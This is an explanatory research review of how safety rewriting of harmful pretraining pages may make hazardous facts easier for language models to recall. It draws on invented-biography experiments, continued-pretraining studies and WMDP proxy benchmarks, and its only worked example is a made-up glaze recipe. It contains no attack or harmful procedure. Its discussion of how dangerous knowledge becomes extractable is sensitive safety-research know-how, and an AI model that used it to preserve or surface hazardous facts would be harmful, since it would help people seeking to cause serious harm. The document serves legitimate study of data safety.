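# How paraphrasing training documents can make hazardous facts easier for models to learn

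## Safety rewriting and what it means for a model to know a fact

Large language models get most of their knowledge from web text, some of which is harmful, such as abuse, incitement, and instructions for fraud or violence. In safety rewriting, also called recontextualization or contextualized rephrasing, the developer has another language model, the rewriter, rewrite each harmful page with warnings and context, and then trains on the new version. Research on how models acquire knowledge suggests that they recall a fact more easily after training on it in several forms. A rewrite that softens a dangerous page but keeps its technical content might therefore teach that content better than the original would.

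A developer who finds a harmful page in the training data can leave it in, delete it or rewrite it. Some researchers suspect that a model needs exposure to harmful text to handle harmful requests well, and this is the main argument for leaving the page in. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this view under the slogan "Bad data may lead to good models". Leaving the page in also loses no information.

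O'Brien and colleagues argue for deletion, at least where the danger lies in knowledge. If a model never learned a dangerous fact, even an attacker who can retrain the model will struggle to extract it, and their results with filtered models supported this on biology questions. Developers already delete a good deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for adult content and unnecessary personal data, but leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for the future.

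Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting harmful documents also removes valuable history and science, whereas rewriting them can preserve the information and teach the model to treat it with care. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the model should still "know about" the topic while the text discourages unsafe use. That goal is plainly right for the Holocaust, one of Maini and colleagues' examples, but less clearly right for technical instructions, because the knowledge itself is hazardous.

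### Memorization and extraction

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models are small by current standards, used about 410 million web documents for the main part of theirs. For a document with tokens t₁ to tₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

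L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

which is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Take an invented and harmless fact:

> Marrowby glaze turns blue when the kiln holds at 940 degrees for six hours.

If "940" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 at that point in the sentence, the token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99 it adds about 0.01, and there is almost nothing left for training to correct. Given the words "Marrowby glaze turns blue when the kiln holds at", a model that assigns 0.99 will nearly always continue with "940 degrees". This ability to reproduce a training text from its opening words is called memorization.

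The same model may well answer 1,200 when asked how hot a potter should fire Marrowby glaze to get a blue bowl. Stating a fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text, called extraction, is a separate ability. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but fails when asked which city he was born in.

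This may be because the loss falls as soon as the model can predict "940" after one particular sequence of words. The model can do that by associating the number with the whole sequence instead of the glaze's name, so it may fail when a question gives the name without that sequence. If the training data state the fact in many wordings, the name is still a reliable cue for the number, but no single sequence of words is. Allen-Zhu and Li found roughly this pattern with invented biographies. Models trained without varied wording could recite the text but answered almost no new questions about it.

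Much of the literature uses "extraction" differently from Allen-Zhu and Li. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), it means getting a model to emit the training text itself. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it generates the other 50. In Allen-Zhu and Li's terms, this tests memorization. Their sense of extraction matters more for hazardous facts, because a person looking for a dangerous detail seldom has the first half of the page that contains it. Removing duplicate pages from the data to limit memorization, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, therefore addresses verbatim copying but not necessarily extraction in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense.

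### Paraphrases and auxiliary views

A text can restate a fact in two rather different ways. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, treat a paraphrase as linguistic variation within a single view of the material. The wording or order changes, but the content and the kind of document stay the same:

> If a potter keeps the kiln at 940 degrees for six hours, Marrowby glaze comes out blue.

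An auxiliary view presents the same knowledge as another kind of document. Lee and colleagues used textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages, on the model of what happens to a well-known research paper, which soon acquires tutorials, explainers and forum threads. A blog version of the glaze might run:

> I ruined three batches before I understood Marrowby glaze. My bowls kept coming out grey because I was in a hurry. The blue needs time as well as heat, so I now hold the kiln at 940 degrees for six hours, and I haven't had a grey bowl since.

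The blog post has the same two numbers, but it also connects them to a symptom (grey bowls), a cause (impatience) and a purpose. Someone might ask about grey bowls, which the original sentence never mentioned. The added connections give a model, like a person, more ways to reach "940", but whether they improve recall has to be tested by experiment.

A light safety rewrite that adds a disclaimer is close to a paraphrase. But Maini and colleagues built their SafeWeb dataset with prompts for formats as varied as podcasts and classroom lectures, and such rewrites look much more like auxiliary views.

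### Harmful tone and hazardous facts

Some text is harmful because of its tone, such as text that insults people, incites violence or glorifies a massacre. Hazardous facts are pieces of technical information that would help someone cause serious harm. They can appear in dry prose, such as a laboratory protocol, and an abusive forum post may contain none.

Pretend for a moment that the glaze recipe is dangerous, and that a web page puts it like this: "Only a cretin gets grey bowls. Hold Marrowby at 940 for six hours and laugh at everyone who can't." One rewriter might return:

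> Kilns cause serious burns, and nobody should run one without training. Marrowby glaze turns blue after six hours at 940 degrees, a firing that beginners should never attempt alone.

This version removes the sneer and adds a warning, but it keeps both numbers. Another rewriter might write only that some glazes need great heat and expert supervision, which removes both the sneer and the recipe. A check for toxic language would probably pass both versions because neither contains insults, even though the first still contains the recipe.

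Research on toxic language starts from the idea that a text's wording can be separated from its content. *Text Detoxification* (2025) aims to make toxic text harmless while "preserving the original stance and intent", but it also reports that existing datasets of such rewrites often drift from the original stance. So a rewriter can change the tone without changing the facts, but a careless or cautious one may lose some of them.

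O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between propensities and knowledge. Propensities, such as toxicity and a readiness to attempt harmful requests, don't require precise information. Knowledge includes precise scientific and engineering facts, which a model learns from a small subset of its training documents. To reconcile their results with earlier ones that seemed to conflict, they hypothesize that exposure to bad text may help with propensities even though deletion works better for knowledge. If they are right, training on a rewritten corpus could make a model both more polite and better informed about dangerous subjects, and a test of politeness would not detect the added knowledge.

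### A chain of four links

The worry about safety rewriting combines four claims: the rewrite keeps the hazardous fact, the fact then appears in more or clearer forms, the model learns it better, and someone can extract it from the model. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and no single kind of experiment tests them all.

Researchers can check whether a rewrite keeps the facts by comparing the texts, without training a model. They list the facts in a source document and calculate the share that its rewrite still states correctly, which is the rewriter's fidelity. The instructions in a published pipeline are weaker evidence because they record what the developer asked for, not what the rewriter produced. Instructions can also conflict, as when Maini and colleagues wanted rewrites to preserve essential facts but also to explain risks "rather than propagating dangerous content".

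Whether rewriting gives the model more versions of a fact depends on the whole training set. If one rewrite replaces one original, the model sees a different version but no more versions than before. The number rises if the developer also keeps the original or rewrites the page several times, or if many pages state the same fact and the rewriter words each differently. Using a dozen prompts spreads a dataset over many genres, but it doesn't by itself give any one fact a dozen versions. A single rewrite could still be clearer than its source, for example by stating in one plain sentence what the original scattered over a page.

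Training experiments test whether a model learns a fact better from rewritten documents. Some teach a model invented facts, which can't appear in its earlier training data. Others use continued pretraining, in which an already pretrained model gets further next-token training on new documents, and a few pretrain whole models on rewritten web text. The most informative experiments are token-matched, meaning that every condition trains on the same amount of text about the target knowledge. Without that control, an apparent benefit from rewriting might come only from the extra text. Safety rewrites complicate the comparison further because warnings take up some of their tokens, leaving fewer for the fact.

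The last claim, that someone can draw the fact out, has to be tested on the finished model. Many such tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. This isn't quite the right measure, because a model can comply and still give wrong answers. When O'Brien and colleagues graded answers to harmful requests, they had the grader consider whether the answer was correct as well as whether the model had tried. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a failed attempt to elicit a verbatim passage does not prove that the model hasn't stored it, and the same caution seems fair for facts. O'Brien and colleagues also found that even their filtered models could use a dangerous fact once it was in the prompt, though they add that a person who can search for the fact has limited need of the model.

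A little arithmetic keeps fidelity apart from learning. Let f be the fidelity of the rewriter, p the average chance that a model can state a fact after training on the original page, and q the same chance after training on a rewrite that kept the fact. If the facts that the rewriter drops appear nowhere else in the data, rewriting leaves the model with more extractable hazardous knowledge than the original pages would when

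f × q > p

If a rewriter loses half the facts, its rewrite is worse than the untouched page only if it more than doubles the model's chance of learning the facts it keeps. On this one measure, a rewrite is worse than deletion whenever f × q exceeds zero, which can happen without any paraphrasing effect. Research on paraphrasing therefore bears mainly on the comparison with the untouched page.

### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

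Researchers can't safely publish a test on how to build a weapon, so they usually test models on proxy questions. The standard set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but the version described in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology. Developers still use the benchmark, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open models.

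Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working procedure. The multiple-choice format can also inflate scores. Random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues got 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, and three language models all picked the right option for 405 of those questions without seeing the question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, scored 72% on the full biology set, but only 46% on a subset of 1,076 questions when it had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. Picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, so a multiple-choice score can overstate a model's ability to extract a fact. *Auditing System-1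 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) adds that contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, is hard to exclude. Comparing original and rewritten documents would also require knowing which page taught the model each fact, and this can't be determined from a total score.

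## Experiments with invented biographies

Web text makes a poor test of whether varied wording helps a model learn a fact. If a model trained on the web correctly gives Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned the answer from his biographies or from a quiz page with the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch only on their biographies. They could then vary how many ways each fact was presented without changing the facts. Several later studies use the same design.

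Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The employer's city depends on the employer, but the other five are independent random choices, so a person's university gives no hint of the employer. For each attribute Allen-Zhu and Li had about 50 sentence templates, and they made a biography by filling in one template per attribute. With details made up for this illustration, one might run:

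> Tamsin Orla Beck was born on March 4, 1951. She grew up in Tulsa, OK. She took her degree at Purdue University. She specialized in Geology. She worked for Eastman Kodak. Her job was in Rochester, NY.

In the simplest condition, each person has one such biography, the six sentences always come in this order, and the full name appears only in the first. The main model had 124 million parameters. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it for a shorter time on a narrower set of examples, in this case questions and answers about half of the people ("Which university did Tamsin Orla Beck study at?"). They then asked it the same six questions about the other half and counted only exact matches as correct. The fine-tuning examples taught the model the question format but contained no facts about the second half of the people, so a correct answer about them had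 to come from their biographies.

### Five conditions

By the end of pretraining, the models predicted the attributes in the biographies with well over 99% accuracy, so they had memorized the text. How well they could answer questions depended heavily on how varied the text was.

| Texts per person | Wording | Sentence order | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | same for everyone | 9.7% |
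| 1 | one | shuffled once | 4.4% |
| 5 | five | same for everyone | about 41% |
| 5 | one | shuffled five ways | 70% |
| 5 | five | shuffled in each text | 96.6% |

Birth dates raised the first model's average to 9.7%. It got 33% of them right, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name, but it averaged only about 5% on the other five attributes. Anyone who answered "New York" to every question about the employer's city would get 13.7% of those right.

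A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each text about 1,350 times, still failed to answer questions about the second half of the people. Full fine-tuning also failed on the second half, although it produced almost perfect answers about the first. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, helped only slightly. This makes it unlikely that the models had learned the answers and then lost them during fine-tuning.

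Shuffling each biography's sentences just once made the models' answers less accurate. This is probably because each person still had a single text, repeated word for word, but only about one biography in six now opened with the birth date, so the models could no longer answer questions about birth dates, the only attribute they had been able to answer questions about before. Shuffling helped only when the model saw the same person's sentences in several orders.

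This exception matters for safety rewriting, because a developer who replaces each harmful page with one rewrite also leaves the model with a single text. Fluent prose alone did not help either. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama, an open language model, write a second set of biographies in a more natural style. A larger model trained on one of these per person answered only 10.0% of the questions.

Five texts per person could have meant five times as much reading, which might explain the gains without any help from variety. The appendix largely rules this out. Every model of the main size trained on the template biographies for 80,000 steps, with 96 sequences of 512 tokens in each step, and a biography averages 73 tokens. The number of passes over 100,000 biographies is therefore

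(96 × 512 × 80,000) / (100,000 × 73) ≈ 540

The model trained on text about each person about 540 times, whether that was one text repeated every time or five texts repeated about 108 times each. Both setups used nearly the same number of tokens, and the gains came from replacing verbatim repeats with varied ones.

### Where the model keeps the fact

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called a hidden state (768 numbers in this model) and uses it to predict the next token. To find out where a fact sits, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained model and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the fact from a hidden state h:

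ŷ = argmaxₖ (W h + b)ₖ

Here k indexes the possible answers, and training adjusts only W, b and a small correction to the model's input layer. Because the probe can do very little computing of its own, it can succeed only if the hidden state already holds the answer in an easily readable form.

The researchers placed probes just before each of the six attributes. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2% just after the name, against a baseline of 1.5%. Its score stayed near that level through the birth date, birth city, university and major, then jumped to almost 100% at the words directly before the employer. So the model had practically no information about where Tamsin Orla Beck worked after reading "Tamsin Orla Beck was born on", and had it only after reading everything up to "She worked for".

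Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic". The model has in effect learned that someone who was born in Tulsa on March 4, 1951 and studied geology at Purdue worked for Kodak. But a question gives only the person's name.

When each person had five wordings with the facts in shuffled order, the same probe scored 99.9% right after the name. Because the order varied, only the name was a reliable cue. The intermediate conditions fit this explanation. With five wordings in a fixed order, the probe could read the birth city for 45% of people and the major for 42% right after the name, but the employer, which came fifth, for only 5.5%.

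The single shuffle fits too. Right after the name, the probe could read the birth month for 26% of people. Suppose the model knew the month only where the birth date came first, and the probe otherwise did no better than its 8.3% baseline. The expected score would then be

1/6 + 5/6 × 8.3% ≈ 24%

which is close to the actual figure.

A second kind of probe received only the person's name as input. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions each model could answer after fine-tuning, which is good evidence that storing a fact with the name makes it extractable. Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer questions, but it couldn't change where the model had stored the facts.

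Repeating the person's name also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every "she" with the full name and left each person with one biography in a fixed order, the accuracy of the employer probe rose from about 2% to more than 50% in the early sentences. With five wordings, still in a fixed order, repeating the name raised it from 5.5% to 98%. Explanatory prose tends to name its subject where the original wrote "it" or "this stuff", so replacing a document with one such rewrite can make its facts easier to extract, even though it adds no new versions.

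Facts that always appear together remain a problem. In another dataset, the university always came before the major and the employer before the employer's city, but the position of each pair varied. Even with two differently worded biographies per person, the probes recovered the second fact of a pair much better once the model had processed the first. The model had associated the paired facts with each other more than with the person.

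A model trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides had a similar weakness. It stored birth dates and majors in an extractable form but did badly on cities, apparently because the state abbreviation beside a city was an easier cue than the person's name.

Other researchers have since found much the same need for variety without using questions. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models of 44 million parameters on invented biographies and tested them on sentence templates that had not been used for that person in training. Shuffling the order of the attributes was crucial, and the models also needed some variety in wording. The biographies repeated the full name in every sentence, so pronouns alone don't explain why the order mattered.

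If the name is the cue, a rewrite that changes the name should lose much of the benefit, and translation experiments suggest that it does. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. But Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found little transfer of invented facts between English and Arabic. For recall in one language, reading a fact in the other was worth only 0.9% as much as reading it in the same language for a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much for a model with 7 billion.

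One likely reason for the difference is that a French text can keep an English name unchanged, whereas Gaber and colleagues transliterated the invented names, so the two versions shared no tokens. They also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, and almost nothing carried over from one copy to the other. This suggests, though neither experiment tested it, that a safety rewrite that replaces "Marrowby glaze" with "a certain glaze" would do little to help a model answer questions about Marrowby, even if it kept the temperature and the time.

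### Help from other people's biographies

A real training set has many versions of some facts and one version of others. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five differently worded and shuffled biographies. The original people, the "minority", kept one shuffled biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities and then tested it on questions about the minority. Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With the biographies that Llama wrote, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

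More exposure to the minority biographies can't explain this. If training lasted the same 80,000 steps, adding celebrity texts meant that each minority person appeared less often than before. The appendix gives celebrity texts a one-in-six chance of selection, but they made up five-sixths of the texts, so it may have swapped the celebrity and minority shares. Each minority person would have appeared about 450 times with the shares as stated, or about 90 times with them swapped, compared with 540 times in the comparison run. The probes showed that the model now stored minority people's attributes with their names too.

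So varied text about some people seems to teach a model a general way of storing facts so that a person's name retrieves them, which it then applies to people described in only one text. Zucchet and colleagues offer a possible explanation. For a long period early in training, their models had learned no facts about individuals but were learning to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. When the researchers gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, this period disappeared. It was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, as expected if attention patterns learned from the frequent people also helped the model learn about the rest. However, everyone in their data had varied biographies, so the experiment explains how a model could learn this way of storing facts but doesn't test whether it helps with a fact that appears in only one wording.

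The spillover was weaker when the celebrity and minority texts differed even slightly in form, for instance when only the minority's biographies repeated the full name. When ordinary text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity biographies, the model had difficulty extracting the biographical facts. The many varied biographies on the web might therefore do little to help a model learn facts from pages on an obscure technical procedure, while varied pages about similar procedures might help more.

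In the original experiment, the model recalled facts better after fine-tuning if it had seen them in several templates. *Facts in Stats* (2025) overstates this result by saying that recall is possible only under that condition. Shuffling a single set of sentences five ways was enough for 70% recall, and recall reached 86.8% for people described in just one text when other people had several.

### Mixing questions into pretraining

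Including questions and answers early in training can have much the same effect as paraphrasing. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, the model was trained from the start on everyone's biographies together with questions and answers about half of the people. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, each of whom had only one fixed biography. With biographies written by Llama, it answered 77.7% correctly.

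The model learned in an odd order. It first learned the answers about the people whose questions it had seen, then memorized their biographies, and only later became able to answer questions about everyone else. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who studies to pass the test. The training mix was also unusual. Questions and answers made up 80% of the tokens, and smaller shares worked less well. For comparison, the first Llama model took about 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a large question-and-answer site.

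Still, the web contains plenty of questions with answers, so facts should be easier to extract from a model pretrained on it than from one trained only on single biographies. A safety rewriter that turns some harmful pages into question-and-answer pages could in principle make other facts easier to extract, including facts on pages it never rewrote. The size of this effect is unknown when the rewritten pages make up a realistic share of the data.

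### From employers to hazardous facts

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. The basic failure persisted when Allen-Zhu and Li later scaled up to a billion parameters and 20 million people, but the effect of paraphrasing may change with model size and training details. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped models of 7 billion parameters or more and slightly hurt a model of 1 billion. Chang and colleagues had found that it worsened factual learning, a conflicting result that Lee and colleagues attributed to the number of texts processed per training step. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that rewriting methods that worked in short runs needed substantial revision before they helped at full scale.

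A bigger difference is that the experiments tested facts with a short answer attached to a name, such as a person's employer, while much dangerous knowledge consists of steps in a fixed order. Some hazardous facts, such as a temperature or a quantity, can have the form that was tested. But a rewriter can't freely shuffle the steps of a procedure, even if it rewords them five times, and in the experiments five wordings without shuffling reached only 41%.

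On the other hand, a model that has memorized a procedure may not need to store every step under the procedure's name. If a question leads it to the first step, each step could cue the next, just as the major cued the employer in Tamsin Beck's biography. The birth date, which came first after the name, was also the easiest attribute to extract when each person had a single text. It is hard to say whether a model would continue from one step to the next in its answer, because each of the six questions asked for only one attribute.

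Safety rewriting also adds material that the template biographies lacked. When Allen-Zhu and Li later measured how much knowledge a model can store, they found that rewriting the same facts in many templates slightly raised its capacity. But when a language model wrote 40 different biographies of each person, it added irrelevant details that varied between versions and used up some of the trained model's capacity. Warnings and historical context may do the same, particularly in a small model, which would offset part of any gain from extra wordings.

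The starting point of 9.7% is also unrealistic, at least for well-known facts, because it comes from a model that had read one text 540 times and nothing else on the subject. A widely discussed web fact appears in news stories, textbooks and forum arguments, and researchers treat such variety as normal. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), for example, describes paraphrasing each biography ten times to imitate the variety in real data. In the original experiment, five varied texts brought accuracy to 96.6%, so a sixth could have added little. One more rewrite of a famous fact should likewise make very little difference.

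### Why rare facts should gain most

Models have more room to improve on rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite "rare but critical data" before pretraining, and say a small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need to know the facts already. They had useful knowledge in mind, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a fact is useful or dangerous. Hazardous details may often be rare in this sense, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that few documents teach precise science.

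The learning curve measured by Gaber and colleagues points the same way. They added invented facts to ordinary web text at controlled rates, always in varied wording, and tested a model of 360 million parameters with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. One curve that they fitted to such results makes accuracy grow with the logarithm of the number of exposures n:

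accuracy = a · log(n + 1) + b

On this curve, going from 1 exposure to 5 adds about 1.1a, while going from 1,000 to 1,004 adds about 0.004a, so the same four documents add about 275 times as much for the rare fact. The curve applies directly only when a developer adds rewrites to the data, because replacing a document with its rewrite does not change n.

The models, however, saw each invented biography hundreds of times in only a few wordings, and memorized it perfectly. A detail on three obscure web pages has few wordings and few exposures, so a model may never store it. Extra wordings can't make a fact easier to retrieve if the model hasn't stored it, although extra documents might help the model store it.

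Large models seem to have less trouble storing facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the frontier models of early 2026 had stored nearly all of the facts in its tests but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and that a fact's popularity affected how easily a model could recall it. Varied wording fixed roughly the same failure in the biography experiments. But the failure rate fell to 11–12% when the frontier models could reason before answering, which Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not do. A person trying to get a dangerous fact out of a current model can also let it reason, so rewriting may add less to what that person can learn than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% suggests.

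Rewriting should therefore help most with facts that appear in very few wordings but often enough for a model to store them, especially if the rewriter produces several versions or states the subject's name more clearly than the original did. This is an inference, because neither experiment measured what new wordings do for a fact that is rare to begin with. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording while each person's share of the training text stayed roughly the same, and Gaber and colleagues varied the number of exposures but always used paraphrases.

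## Experiments that add new documents to pretrained models

The models in the biography experiments were trained only on biographies. A commercial model is also trained on billions of other pages, which might supply the variety that a single biography lacked, or make the model forget what it learned from any one page. Researchers can test this by taking a model partway through pretraining, mixing new documents into its ordinary training text and checking what it learns. Plain paraphrasing does worse in these experiments than it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's, and auxiliary views do better than paraphrases.

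### Invented passages during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions and the exact order of its training data. They used 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, they replaced a little of the normal text with invented passages. Forty of the passages appeared ten times each in identical words, another 40 appeared ten times each in varying paraphrase, and the last 40 appeared once each.

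Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences as a test. Five were copies of sentences in the passage, five were rewordings of those, and five required the model to combine several facts. The score was the log probability the model gave to the missing words, so a rise of 1 means their probability became about 2.7 times as high.

The score jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which it partly forgets. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same pattern for whole batches of training text. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, and then slowly rose.

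Repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing on all three kinds of sentence. This is unsurprising for the copied sentences, but based on the biography experiments, one would expect paraphrasing to produce larger gains on the reworded ones. The model forgot the repeated passages faster, though, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two conditions were roughly equal.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues tracked R, the share of the total gain that remained t steps after its peak. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

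R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The researchers also ran the experiment with much smaller batches. (A batch is the set of text sequences that the model processes before each update of its parameters.) For the reworded sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model had these values of a:

| Tokens seen before the experiment | Repeated, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrased, batch of 2,048 | Repeated, batch of 128 | Paraphrased, batch of 128 |
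|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Paraphrasing slowed forgetting only modestly in the large batches, and by the latest version the advantage on reworded sentences had disappeared. Paraphrasing gave no advantage in the small batches.

Two features of the design make it unsafe to draw conclusions about paraphrasing from this experiment. The repeated and paraphrased conditions used different passages, so one set of facts may have been easier to learn. The instructions also told GPT-4 to paraphrase "clearly and concisely", and it seems to have dropped content as a result. In the one example printed in the paper, the paraphrase of the Mars passage is about a third shorter than the original. It omits the sentence about Zorgon's vision for the wellbeing of Mars' inhabitants,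 although one of the five copied test sentences tests that fact. The paraphrases may therefore have taught less partly because they left facts out, not because the model failed to learn the facts they contained. All nine dates in the passage survived, though, which suggests that a casual rewrite won't necessarily lose the precise details first.

Chang and colleagues extended the forgetting curves to estimate when the gain would disappear entirely. For reworded sentences in the middle version of the model, this came roughly 90 billion tokens after the last exposure, with or without paraphrasing. They argue that the model never learns a fact that appears less often than that, however long training lasts, because it forgets each exposure before the next.

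Suppose five pages state a fact and are spread evenly over 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. The fact then appears once every 300 billion tokens, which on this account is too seldom for the model to learn it. If the developer keeps those pages and adds three rewrites of each, the fact appears once every 75 billion tokens, which could be often enough. The threshold for learning is a very rough estimate. The researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, and they warn that the true threshold probably differs from their estimate and varies with the kind of knowledge.

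### Papers, court opinions and medical cases

The Mars passages still resemble biographies, with names, dates and offices. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how models learn material that builds on other knowledge, so they collected 36 real documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve US federal appeals court opinions and twelve medical case reports. All appeared after the training data cutoff for OLMo-2, the successor to Chang and colleagues' model. The researchers also searched that data for each document's title and ten of its sentences, and found no matches.

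GPT-4.1 paraphrased each document paragraph by paragraph. Its instructions were stricter than Chang and colleagues' and listed what it had to preserve, such as doses, timelines and laboratory values in the medical cases. The paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals on average. For the auxiliary views, GPT-5 planned a set of textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about each document, and the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them.

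The test had 6,435 factual and 430 inference items. Each factual item is a sentence from the source, rewritten as a self-contained statement that ends with the answer. For example, an item from a hypothetical paper on Marrowby glaze might read "According to the paper, after six hours at 940 degrees Marrowby glaze turns ___". Answering an inference item requires facts from several sentences. Lee and colleagues scored the items by log probability, as Chang and colleagues had, and also made multiple-choice versions of 4,515 factual and 322 inference items.

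They compared four training conditions:

- the source document, repeated
- the source and nine paraphrases of it, in rotation
- the source, the nine paraphrases and the auxiliary views
- the auxiliary views only

All four were matched in token count, so each auxiliary view replaced some copies of the source or its paraphrases. In the main experiments, each condition contained roughly 41 million tokens about the 36 documents, equivalent to reading each source document about 195 times.

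Most of the runs used a fresh learning-rate schedule and fairly small batches. For the run closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from an intermediate version, with its original data and schedule, and used batches of 1,024 sequences. The results after 100 steps were:

| Training text | Factual, multiple choice | Inference, multiple choice | Factual, log probability | Inference, log probability |
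|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new documents | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 | −14.79 |
| Source, repeated | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 | −12.85 |
| Source and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 | −12.53 |
| Source, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 | −10.82 |
| Auxiliary views only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 | −10.62 |

Paraphrasing made practically no difference to the multiple-choice scores. Assuming the questions are independent, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for each factual score and nearly 3 points for each inference score, so the gaps between the second and third rows are well within the noise. The auxiliary views clearly helped. Repeating the source raised factual accuracy by 2.9 points over the untrained baseline, while training on the same number of tokens of auxiliary views raised it by 8.0. On the inference questions, the gains were 0.8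 points from repetition and 9.6 from auxiliary views.

The auxiliary views seem to have done better because they explain the material differently, as the glaze blog did when it connected the firing time to grey bowls. They contained less distinct text than the sources and nine paraphrases, about 1.6 million distinct tokens versus about 2.2 million by the paper's counts. They also did not leak the answers to the inference questions, since they contained the exact answer phrases no more often than the sources did.

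The size of the gain depended on the setting. In a smaller-batch comparison without the extra copies of the source and paraphrases, the best factual accuracy was 0.380 for the source, 0.389 with paraphrases and 0.399 with auxiliary views only. The order is the same, but the last two scores are barely distinguishable. The gap on inference was still large, with scores of 0.415 with paraphrases and 0.465 with auxiliary views only. This suggests that auxiliary views more reliably improve a model's ability to use a document's knowledge than its recall of single facts.

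A light safety rewrite is close to a paraphrase, so in large batches it should teach a model about as much as another copy of the original. A lecture or podcast made from the page might teach more, but the auxiliary views gave the model about 27 texts on each document, while a developer who rewrites each page once gives it only one. No condition tested a single auxiliary view in place of each source. The mixture of genres seems to matter less than the number of texts. When Lee and colleagues trained on only textbook chapters, only blog posts or only question-and-answer pages, factual accuracy stayed between 0.388 and 0.398, and mixing all three gave 0.398.

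### Worse recall of exact wording

The repeated source did better on one measure in the table, factual log probability, scoring −10.00 compared with −11.99 for auxiliary views only. On a typical item, the model trained only on auxiliary views gave the exact answer words about one-seventh the probability that the repeated-source model did (e^1.99 ≈ 7.3), even though it picked the right option more often in the multiple-choice test.

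The likely reason is that the text the model trained on often lacked the exact wording of the answers. The auxiliary views contained only 33% of the factual answer phrases word for word, compared with 70% for the sources. The sources presumably fall short of 100% because the question writer could adjust an answer to fit its question. A model that has learned the idea in other words can still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test.

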